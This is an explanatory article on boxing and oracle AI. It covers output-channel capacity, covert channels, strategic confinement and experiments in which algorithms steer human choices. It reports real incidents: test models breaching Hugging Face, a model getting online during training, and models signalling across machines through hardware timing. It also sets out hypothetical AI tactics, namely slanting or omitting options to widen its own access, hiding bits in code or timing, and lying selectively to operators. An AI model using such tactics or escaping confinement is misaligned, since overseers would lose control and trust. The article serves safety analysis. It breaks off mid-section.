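# Influence through an AI system's output channel, and limiting and monitoring what passes through it

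## What the output channel is, who reads it and why that matters

The output channel of an AI system is any path by which information leaves the system and reaches a person or another machine. For a chatbot, this includes the text on the screen, any files it writes, and the time it takes to reply if a person or machine records it. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that act directly, by running programs, sending messages or controlling equipment. Engineers can remove those abilities, but the system can still influence events through people who act on its answers.

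An operator is a person who reads an AI system's outputs and can act on them, including by changing the system's permissions. Boxing means making an AI system safer by restricting its connections to the world without changing its internals. An oracle is an AI system that is only permitted to answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested that name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong.

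Researchers measure the information passing through a channel in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so an oracle that can only answer yes or no gives at most one bit per question. A choice among eight equally likely options carries three bits, because three yes-or-no choices have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. In general, a choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits.

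Suppose a company keeps a capable model on a computer with no network connection. Four engineers type in questions about the company's software, read the answers on a screen and act on the ones they find convincing. They may rewrite some code or give the model another set of files to work with. The model doesn't directly change anything outside its own machine, but after a month its answers have changed the company's software and may have changed the model's permissions too.

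### Three routes through the reader

The model on that computer can influence people through open persuasion. For example, an engineer asks why a nightly job keeps failing, and the model answers, with reasons, that it could find the cause within minutes if it had access to the server logs. The engineer can read the whole answer, show it to a colleague and refuse. Manipulation is influence that works by misleading people or exploiting their biases rather than by giving them good reasons, so whether the answer is manipulative depends on how good its reasons are. The engineer may find that hard to judge because she does not know why the job is failing.

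A model can steer its reader without arguing for anything. Suppose an engineer asks for possible repairs, and the model finds five but lists only three, putting first the one that would widen its own access. Every description on the list may be accurate, so an engineer who checks each one will find nothing wrong. The influence comes from the order of the list and the omission of the other two repairs.

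Covert content is information in a message, or in the message's timing, that the reader or inspector is not meant to notice. It goes past the engineers to someone else. Suppose the model writes a long piece of code and at forty places has two equally good names to choose from. Those forty choices can encode forty bits, which another program that later processes the code could decode. The engineers carry the message out of the room with the code, however sceptical they are.

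Being well informed gives a reader some protection against a bad argument, but less against a slanted list. The routes also differ in how much output they need. An argument takes sentences, whereas the choice of which of eight repairs to list first takes only three bits. Covert content can use any freedom the system has in wording or timing, but the message will be slow if that freedom is small. A limit on the amount of output therefore restricts some routes more than others. A single answer can use all of them at once.

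### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists studied the covert route decades before any AI system needed confining. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a program, the customer, that passes confidential data to another program, the service, which belongs to someone else. The service might leak the data to its owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of it, whereas if the service did its job badly, the customer would have the wrong outputs as evidence. The confinement problem is to constrain the service so that it cannot transmit information to any program except the customer.

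Fairly ordinary access rules can stop the service from leaking a customer's data in crude ways, such as storing it until the service's owner calls, writing it to a file in the owner's directory or sending the owner a message. The bill is harder to control because the owner must receive a copy to collect the money. If the service sets the amount, it can encode the customer's data in the digits. A bill for $47.13 looks unremarkable but could reveal the last four digits of an account number. If the amount can be anything from $0.00 to $99.99, there are 10,000 possible bills, so each can carry about 13 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

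A service can also signal by varying its load on the shared machine while a second program measures the changes in speed. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will still get the information through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. He reserved the term "covert channel" for paths like this one, which were not intended to carry information at all, and called the bill a "legitimate channel". Later writers use the terms more loosely. In Lampson's terms, an AI system's answers are a legitimate channel, but they can still contain covert content.

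Lampson's remedies run from most to least severe. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, is sufficient but, in his words, "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The next remedy, which he called masking, lets the customer determine everything that goes into the channel. For the bill, the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount, and the service can only accept or reject it. For system load, the operating system would have to slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity until the load matched a specification. That may take a lot of resources, so Lampson offered a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to limit the channel's capacity. Proposals to cap an AI system's output take this approach. The residual capacity is whatever can still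 pass after all the limits and filters.

Lampson treated the caller as a safe destination, the only party entitled to receive anything from the confined program. But when the program is an AI system and the caller is an engineer with a question, the system could persuade or steer the engineer through its answers. Even perfect confinement in Lampson's sense would not prevent this.

The other change concerns masking, which works only if the customer can compute the bill. Nobody can compute in advance the answer they want a model to find. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes a customer in this position, who can check that a bill is roughly plausible but not that it is exactly right. The only remaining guarantee is that the leak cannot exceed the capacity of the channel times the number of messages. At 13 bits a bill, that limit is about 160 bits for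 twelve monthly bills. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents built on language models routinely put their users in this position, because a trained system has no complete specification to check its behaviour against, and that even a very small leak may then do great harm.

### From confined programs to boxed AI

The idea of confining an intelligent machine and using only its outputs goes back at least to Eric Drexler in 1986. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally lead to release within some years of the prisoner's own time. The masters would open the door because the advice was good, even though the link was still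 as thin as they had made it.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would keep the first superhuman systems sealed off until they understood them. Yampolskiy (2011) took up this idea in *Leakproofing the singularity*. He defined an "AI Confinement Problem", which he traced back to Lampson, and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay harmful effects. *The AI containment problem*, an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, explains that an AI system with control over its processor's cooling fan could use the fan as a covert channel to send Morse code.

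*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the standard early treatment of oracles. It assumes that a system more intelligent than humans might have flawed goals and great power to pursue them, and examines how much it would help if the system could only answer questions. It concludes that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". The paper covers physical security, ways to measure an oracle's accuracy and attempts to give it safe goals. According to LessWrong's summary, it also covers psychological vulnerabilities that an oracle could exploit through social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people into doing something). Dependence is a further risk, since people who rely on an oracle may stop checking it.

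By 2017 the same concerns had appeared in engineering guidelines. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) described how to build container software for studying intelligent programs, with protection against information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks from inside the container. Of these threats, social engineering targets people rather than software. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, makes a similar division, asking whether people can prevent the system from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from convincing them to let it out. For years, role-played experiments with one person as the AI and another as its gatekeeper were nearly the only evidence on the second question, and the rest was argument about machines that did not yet exist.

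### Safe enough to read, useful enough to ask

Closing an output channel makes it safe but also useless. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says the central difficulty is finding a channel that cannot be used to manipulate the operators but still carries information that matters to larger events. Its example is a system that reports only whether a theorem, chosen beforehand by people, has a proof in standard set theory. It seems possible to extract that much safely, but nobody knows how to use reliable reports of this kind to avert a catastrophe.

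The four engineers face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They could ask the model whether a given file contains a fault and restrict it to answering yes or no. One bit leaves no room for an argument and little for a hidden message, but the engineers would then have to find and repair the fault themselves. So they allow a line number, then a suggested repair, and then an explanation, because they need to know why a repair should work before installing it. Each step makes the model more useful and gives it more room to influence them. The explanation lets them check the repair, but it is also the best place for the model to persuade them.

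Arbital's standard is high, and a company that wants its software to work can be content with much less than a change in the course of history. Boxed AI has also turned out to be more useful for mathematics than the theorem example suggests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used an unreleased version of its Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But the mathematicians received a proof they could read, which is a far larger output than a verdict. Proposals for a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short fixed list, are attempts to find a workable output size between a verdict and an essay.

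### Offline training and internal-only models in 2026

For most of its history this debate was about hypothetical machines, but in the second half of 2026 the leading laboratories began to disconnect real models from the internet. After test models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one. On 20 September an in-house model got online during a training run, and the company stopped its top training work for 11 days. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's most advanced models now train on a cached copy of the web, and will until better safeguards exist. Anthropic had cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations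 on 9 October.

Lampson's remark about total isolation still applies. Constantin reported that OpenAI cannot yet isolate its training completely, because tests need some outside links to run and to let people watch them. A link for watching is itself an output channel. The company also had teams of its strongest models attack the new arrangement, and some of them passed signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. Lampson described this kind of channel 53 years earlier, in his example of system load. OpenAI has since added monitoring for such signals.

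A disconnected model still has readers, because staff have to look at what it produces in order to train it, test it and decide what to do with it next. They do this when there is least reason to trust the model. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes models moving from sandboxes during research to closely monitored internal deployment, and only then to outside customers. The company's own employees are therefore the first people to act on a new model's answers.

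Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. One option under discussion, favored by some, is to reserve future frontier models for internal use, perhaps giving outsiders access only through particular products. Others want to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous, and their number doesn't show how common either view is. One researcher worries that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which directly concerns people whose job is to read model outputs.

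An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the internal-only proposal by saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to say this. Keeping a model in-house would also have real benefits, since outsiders could not misuse it and it would not be talking to millions of strangers. For influence through the output channel, however, the reply seems right. An internal-only model has fewer readers, but a larger share of them are operators. A member of the public who follows bad advice from a chatbot can usually damage only their own affairs, whereas a laboratory employee may be able to change the model's training or permissions.

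## How much a narrow link carries, and why counting bits does not bound the harm

A laboratory whose staff must read a model's answers can still limit how much they read. Counting bits seems the cleanest way to set that limit, because the limit holds regardless of the model's goals or capabilities. An oracle that picks one of 1,024 prepared answers sends log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. An oracle that answers one yes-or-no question a day sends at most 365 bits in a year.

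Both figures are maxima, since they treat the possible answers as equally likely. An engineer who already expects a yes learns little from hearing it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured the surprise of an outcome with probability p as −log₂ p. The entropy of a source is its average surprise:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With N equally likely answers, each p is 1/N and the formula gives log₂ N again. If an oracle answers yes nine times in ten, its entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits per answer. At one answer a day, that is about 171 bits a year.

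A designer can't rely on the lower figure, because a sender is free to change how often it uses each symbol. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) therefore defines a channel's capacity as the most information it can carry under any pattern of use. A model that normally says yes nine times in ten could start saying no half the time if it had something to send, so a safety limit has to allow for the full bit per answer, whatever the entropy of the model's past answers.

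Noise lowers the capacity. If X is what the sender sends and Y is what the recipient receives, the capacity is the maximum of H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a faulty line randomly flips one in ten yes-or-no answers, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so each answer carries at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

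### The information in a written reply

English is highly predictable, so a page of it carries far less information than its alphabet would allow. With 26 letters and a space, a random character carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) gives the figures Shannon published in 1951 from tables of letter frequencies: 4.03 bits per character when he allowed for how common each letter is, 3.32 when he also used the previous letter, and 3.1 when he used the previous two.

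Shannon had no tables for longer stretches, so he asked a person to guess each next character until they got it right. The fewer guesses a character took, the less information it carried. His only subject was reportedly his wife. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Fewer than 20% of first guesses were right at the start of a sentence, compared with nearly 80% after about 100 characters. The researchers extrapolated to unlimited context and estimated 1.22 bits per character, a little below Shannon's 1.3.

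At roughly six characters per word, counting the space, a 50-word reply has 300 characters and carries about 370 bits. A 300-word reply carries about 2,200 bits. Shannon also estimated an upper bound of 5.9 bits per word, according to *The NLP Engine* (2015), which would give about 300 and 1,800 bits. By either estimate, a 50-word reply can hold about as much information as a year of daily yes-or-no answers.

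The estimates depend a good deal on method. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists published figures from 0.6 to 1.77 bits per character, which would put the 50-word reply between 180 and 530 bits. A newer method uses language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) applied a model to 925 Reddit stories and got a result consistent with 1 bit per character. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the figure for web text is still falling slowly after 10,000 characters of context, so a long reply carries somewhat less per word than a short one. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.74 bits per character for GPT-5 and 0.77 for people, using the same estimator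 on both, so model prose seems to be about as predictable as human prose.

The disagreement hardly matters to a designer, because even the lowest estimate gives a 50-word reply 18 times the information of a choice among 1,024 answers. What the reader or filter will accept matters more. If nobody checks that the reply's 300 characters form sensible English, they can carry 300 × 4.75, or about 1,430 bits. If the reply has to pass as an answer to a question about a failing nightly job, far fewer texts are acceptable, so it can carry fewer bits than the general figure for English suggests.

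### Silence, delay and order

A bit count is correct only if it includes every difference that a recipient could notice. An oracle limited to yes and no can usually also fail to answer, so there are three possible outcomes. This raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits a day and about 579 bits a year. If a log records the second at which the answer arrives, and the model can choose among sixty seconds, there are 2 × 60 = 120 distinguishable messages, which carry nearly 7 bits, most of them in the timing.

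Delays can reveal information even when nobody intends them to. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, describe an attack on Secure Shell, a system for typing commands to a distant computer. Secure Shell sends each keystroke over the network immediately, so an eavesdropper who sees only when the packets travel can reduce the search for a password by a factor of at least 250, or about 8 bits.

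When symbols take different lengths of time, Moskowitz and Kang divide the average information per symbol by the average time per symbol, and look for the mix that makes this ratio largest. Suppose a model always gives the same reply but can send it after one minute or after two. If it uses both delays equally often, it sends 1 bit every 1.5 minutes, or 0.667 bits per minute. Choosing the one-minute delay about 62% of the time raises the rate slightly, to 0.694 bits per minute.

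A list can carry information through which items it includes and how it orders them. If a model finds five possible repairs and lists three of them for an engineer, it can select and order them in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways. The selection and order can therefore carry up to 5.9 bits, in addition to any information in the descriptions of the repairs.

| What the recipient gets | Distinguishable messages | Bits |
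|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or silence | 3 | 1.58 |
| Three of five repairs, in order | 60 | 5.9 |
| Yes or no, in one of 60 recorded seconds | 120 | 6.9 |
| One of 1,024 prepared answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten items, ranked | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Yes or no every day for a year | 2³⁶⁵ | 365 |
| A 50-word reply in English | (estimate) | about 370 |
| A 300-word reply in English | (estimate) | about 2,200 |

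### What a limit on bits guarantees

Once the designer has counted every kind of symbol, n messages of at most C bits each can carry at most n × C bits in total. This leakage bound requires no assumption about the sender. However intelligent the sender is, it cannot convey more than ten bits by choosing among 1,024 answers.

Issa and colleagues show that if an output leaks ℓ bits, it multiplies someone's chance of guessing any secret fact correctly by at most 2 to the power ℓ. Ten bits can therefore raise a one-in-a-million chance to about one in a thousand. The bound holds even for facts that the designer never thought to protect.

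They define leakage by this improvement in guessing because Shannon's capacity can understate how much leaks. On the line that flips one answer in ten, the capacity is 0.53 bits. But a recipient who starts with a fifty-fifty guess ends up right 90% of the time, an improvement by a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Capacity measures how much a sender can transmit reliably over many uses, but a good guess may be enough for a thief.

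Capacity can also mislead when it is a long-run rate. Moskowitz and Kang constructed a channel whose first bit takes one clock tick to send, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They proposed a "small message criterion", under which a designer states how long a message the system may leak, how accurately and in what time. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a high continuous rate would compromise.

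Even a correct count of the bits does not bound the harm, because the harm depends on what the bits reveal. One bit about a 128-bit encryption key can double a thief's chance of guessing it, from one in 2¹²⁸ to one in 2¹²⁷, which is no help in practice. But one bit about whether someone has a disease can turn a fifty-fifty guess into a certainty.

### One bit spent on the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt's note of June 2026 is about this gap between information and harm. He accepts the leakage bound but objects when a designer concludes that, because little can leak, little harm can follow. That conclusion depends on the sender not using its few bits to send the most damaging fact. A strategic sender may use them that way, and he calls the resulting difficulty the strategic confinement problem.

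Suppose a clinic sends a patient's record, a million bits long, to an outside billing service. The clinic checks the bill so closely that the service can choose only whether the last digit is odd or even, so the service can leak one bit. An arbitrary bit of the record would reveal something like a fragment of an old phone number. But suppose an insurer owns the service, and 5% of patients have a hereditary disease that the insurer would rather not cover. The service makes the digit odd if the patient has the disease and even if not. If the digit is odd, the insurer turns the patient down. The insurer has received only a millionth as many bits as the record contains, but the patient is about as badly off as if the whole record had leaked.

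The two parties have to agree on what the bit is about. They could do this with a message, and naming one position in a million-bit record takes about 20 bits. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents can often agree without one. In the clinic example, both parties know what insurers care about, and each can expect the other to think of the disease first. Game theorists call such an obvious common choice a Schelling point. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which may be a single yes or no. The parties would also have to settle whether odd means ill or healthy. Neither choice is obvious, so they might need some earlier contact or a few trial bills.

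The note is an argument and contains no experiment of its own. To support the claim about Schelling points, Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models converged on the same conventions in coordination games. He adds that, according to preliminary work, how reliably independent agents converge depends on repeated interaction and on what they already share.

Parts of the argument are old. Moskowitz and Kang warned in 1994 that capacity is not a sufficient measure when a message is short and very sensitive, and Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that security researchers have long weighed leaks by their value to an attacker. He also overstates the contrast with ordinary software when he says that an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than an arbitrary fragment of the record. The program's author may well have a reason, and a dishonest programmer could have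 written the odd-or-even rule in 1973. Trained agents differ because they might arrive at such a rule without anyone planning it, in which case there would be no dishonest programmer to catch and no line of code for the clinic to find.

### Conditions that would restore the bound on harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would justify inferring little harm from few bits: the sender is not strategic, the parties cannot coordinate on a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is below that fact's entropy.

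If the billing program is short and the clinic can read its code, the clinic might be able to show that the sender is not strategic. This is much harder for a trained model, which has no complete specification. A strategic model would also be acceptable if its goals kept it from harming the customer, but Schroeder de Witt thinks it is difficult to specify goals that reliably do this.

Preventing coordination would mean controlling the knowledge and expectations that the two parties share. Two language models trained on much the same public text already share many of these before they communicate. Security engineers have good tools for controlling who can communicate with whom, but Schroeder de Witt concedes that it is far less clear what tools could control common knowledge.

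The capacity condition is the one a designer can meet by engineering. In the clinic example, a disease that affects 5% of patients has an entropy of 0.29 bits. If the clinic switches odd and even at random on one bill in five, the capacity falls just below that, to 0.28 bits, and the condition holds. But an odd bill still raises the chance that the patient is ill from 5% to about 17%. An insurer doesn't need certainty to refuse someone, so much of the harm remains.

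Keeping the channel's capacity below the fact's entropy therefore seems too weak a requirement. It stops the sender from conveying the fact reliably, but it doesn't stop the recipient from acting on a better guess. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt writes that the channel would have to carry "almost no information" about the damaging fact. This stricter requirement is the one to use, and it is close to requiring the designer to close the channel.

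### When the recipient is an operator

The insurer in this example is an accomplice. It wants the secret, knows there may be a code and looks for it. An operator who asks a model for help does none of this, so much of the channel is useless for influencing her. If an answer arrives after 41 seconds instead of 40, she will ignore the difference. Influence over her depends on how many outputs would lead her to do different things, which is usually far fewer than the number a machine could tell apart.

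However, an operator supplies a convention whenever she asks a question. If she asks whether a model is safe to connect to the network and intends to act on the answer, yes and no already have an agreed meaning, and one bit decides whether the model is connected. Here the operator chooses the subject, whereas the billing service could choose which fact to leak. She can therefore reduce the possible harm by not asking the model the most consequential questions.

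A strategic model can still choose when to mislead the person asking it questions. Suppose an oracle answers 365 yes-or-no questions in a year, 364 honestly, and lies only when asked whether its own access should be widened. Its accuracy is 99.7%, and it sends no more bits than an honest oracle would.

Economists have studied how much a sender can influence a wary reader. In the standard model, called Bayesian persuasion, the sender publicly commits to a rule for what it will report, and the reader updates her beliefs correctly and then does whatever is best for her. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) adds a limit on the number of different messages. A sender never needs more messages than the reader has actions, so if the reader can only approve or refuse, a one-bit channel gives the sender as much influence as unlimited prose. With more actions available, extra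 messages can help, but by less and less. Adding one message to a set of k raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k−1) of its value, which is 100% for a fourth message and 2% for a 102nd.

In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Le Treust and Tomala (2017) consider a channel too small to carry even one bit per decision. In their example, a firm wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. The investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if it is good with probability at least 7/8. If the firm can send one two-valued message per project, it does best to report "good" for every good project and for one bad project in seven. A "good" report is then right exactly 7/8 of the time, so the investors approve 57.1% of the projects, although only half are good.

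Then the investors cut the firm's time, so that it has only one message for every two projects. If it reports on only half of the projects, approvals fall to 28.6%. If it gives one verdict on each pair, approvals are 33.3%. With a large number of projects, the firm can encode its reports on all of them together, and approvals approach 51.9%, so halving the messages lowers them by only about 5 percentage points. Without any messages, the investors would approve nothing. The channel allows half a bit per project, which is less than the one bit of entropy in a project's quality, yet the firm keeps about nine tenths of its influence.

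Unlike these investors, an unsuspecting operator does not know the rule behind the model's reports. If the investors took every report at face value, the firm could call every project good and get them all approved. By Shannon's formula, a report that never varies carries zero bits, because anyone who knows the rule learns nothing from it. But it still influences a reader who believes a bad project would have got a different report. The amount of information a model sends therefore does not limit how far it can mislead a trusting operator. She would probably stop trusting the model after several failed projects, so the danger is greatest with questions that are rare or whose answers take years to check.

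A short list of permitted answers can still protect her if she decides beforehand what she will do on a yes and on a no. The model can then bring about only those two actions, whatever she believes. If both are safe, the most a false answer can do is lead her to take the worse of the two. Her plan provides this protection, so it would work equally well if the model put its yes or no at the end of a long essay, as long as she kept to the plan after reading it.

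### Harm that needs many bits

Some harms do require a large transfer. Schroeder de Witt accepts that where the harm is spread over many bits of a record, ordinary limits on capacity are often enough and the older reasoning still applies. Suppose a company holds the names and addresses of 100,000 customers, at 200 bits each, or 20 million bits in total. A model that gives a hundred 10-bit answers a day would need about 55 years to send the file, even if it used every answer for this. Copying a large model's own weights is an extreme case of the same kind. But the limit protects only the file as a whole. The model could send a single address in 20 answers, and that may be enough to harm a customer who is hiding from someone.

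The same holds for an operator when the harm requires her to learn something long. A model restricted to ten bits a day cannot teach her an unfamiliar laboratory procedure of several pages within any useful time, but it might still recommend a procedure that she can look up elsewhere.

A designer therefore has to ask how much of what is needed to cause the harm is already on the far side of the link. A 50-bit password can open a million-bit archive if the recipient has access to it. A short answer can also secure a permission. Suppose an engineer asks the model whether it is safe to connect its server to the network, the model says yes, and she believes it and connects the server. The answer uses one bit of the day's allowance, and nothing the model sends over the new connection counts against the limit.

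## Steering people with single answers, rankings and suggestions

Real readers are less consistent than the investors in economic models, who always do what is best for them given what they know. Experimenters have measured how far a small signal can move real readers. In one set of experiments, a program steered people's choices without using any words.

### An adversary that controls only the rewards

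Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had people choose 100 times between two squares. After each choice, people saw whether they had earned a cent or nothing. A program, the adversary, set which squares would pay before each choice. Its task was to make people prefer a target square that the researchers had picked beforehand.

This would be easy if the adversary could reward only the target, so the researchers made it assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. Once a square had been assigned all 25, it received no more. If a square still had rewards left near the end, the software assigned them to the last trials. Someone who clicked at random would therefore get the same number of rewards from each square on average.

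The adversary needed far more training games than live volunteers could play, so the researchers first built a substitute for the volunteers. They trained a small neural network on records of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary, so that it could predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then froze this "learner model" and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error scored with points. The adversary earned a point whenever the learner model chose the target. At each step it received the trial number, the count of rewards already assigned to each square, and the learner model's internal summary of the game so far.

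The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 new people. The learner model tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used the model's summary to place the next reward. People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

Simulations showed that the adversary did this by rewarding the target early. Once a player had settled on the target, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to trials on which the player was unlikely to click that square, so most of those rewards went unseen. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. These tactics depended on accurately modelling how people learn. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human records reached only 58% against the human learner model.

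Dezfouli and his coauthors used the same method on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 shapes and received no information about the person's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The other task was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could entrust any part of it to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the entrusted amount, and the adversary returned none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled sum. A version trained to maximise its own earnings began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid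 at random. A version trained to equalise the two players' earnings also succeeded in games with 155 people, so the method can serve benign goals too.

### The choice engineering competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the two-square game. It defined choice engineering as the use of quantitative models to shape people's choices, whereas choice architecture relies on psychological rules of thumb. To compare the two, it announced a competition to design the most effective reward schedule, with 25 rewards for each option. In the paper's simulations, a simple learning algorithm chose the target 55% of the time when all the target's rewards came first. A fixed schedule optimised for that algorithm raised this to 64%, and a program that adapted to each choice raised it to 70%. Schedules optimised for the wrong model of the chooser achieved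 52% or 53%, less than the rule of thumb's 55%.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to steer people towards a target option. The entry was based on the idea that people like regularity. It rewarded the target at predictable, slowly lengthening intervals, and broke the pattern whenever the person tried the other option. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. This entry beat all the others, with people choosing the target 69.8% of the time.

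The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes instead that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The disagreement may come from the rules, under which fixed schedules and adaptive programs were judged separately. Either way, an entry based on one general idea about people did about as well as Dezfouli's trained adversary, so a system may not need detailed records of its readers to steer them.

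The steering cost people very little money. Among those who faced the winning program, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the rest collected 24.6, a difference worth about three cents.

Some people are also much harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed adversarial rewards with small, interpretable models of the person choosing. They classed 36% of people as resistant and found that behaviour before the manipulation predicted who would be susceptible. They propose using such models to detect manipulation, but an adversary could use the same prediction to choose targets.

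### One recommendation, with or without reasons

A single piece of advice can influence people's judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each participant read advice for or against pushing. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a supporting argument. The experiment took place in May 2023 with answers ChatGPT had given in December 2022, and the analysis covers 1,269 people.

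Among participants who read a recommendation from ChatGPT without an argument, 77% approved of pushing when ChatGPT favoured it and 23% when ChatGPT opposed it. With an argument, the figures were 70% and 27%, which were not statistically significantly different from those without one. The researchers suggest that people welcome any advice that relieves them of a painful choice. They counted only participants who could correctly recall the advice and its source, so the effect on careless readers may be smaller. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* similarly found that recommendations could strengthen or reverse people's gender stereotypes about as well without explanations as with them.

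Factual judgments can be just as easy to overturn when people are unsure of them. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

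When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some of their own judgment. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident at the start (66 on a 100-point scale) than those who reversed them (49).

People gave in to the AI less often in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, where they judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer on 32.7% of trials when an AI disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. In an older experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, people had to pick a terrorist from a group. Nobody picked person C unprompted, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had.

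### The order of search results

*Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) reviews studies of eye movements and clicks, which show that the top search result gets most of the attention and the results below it get rapidly less. Few people look beyond the six or seven results visible on a desktop screen before scrolling. Choosing which of seven results goes first takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, and ordering all seven takes log₂ 7! ≈ 12.3 bits.

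Biased search rankings can shift people's opinions, which the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson called the "search engine manipulation effect". *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) summarises research which found that the effect is strongest in people without firm prior opinions, who often do not notice it. The ranking determines which pages they open, but nearly all the arguments that change their minds are in the pages themselves, which other people wrote.

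It is uncertain how far this extends to other kinds of list. *The Ranking Effect* (Chandrasekharan, 2025) notes that there is little experimental work on how rank in a social media feed affects people's view of the content. The situation of an engineer reading a model's three suggested repairs is even less like that of a voter using a search engine, because the engineer can read the whole list in a minute.

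### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

An AI system can influence people through autocomplete while they write down their own views. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and her colleagues, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, a second received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them with a key press, and a third read a list of the same arguments before writing.

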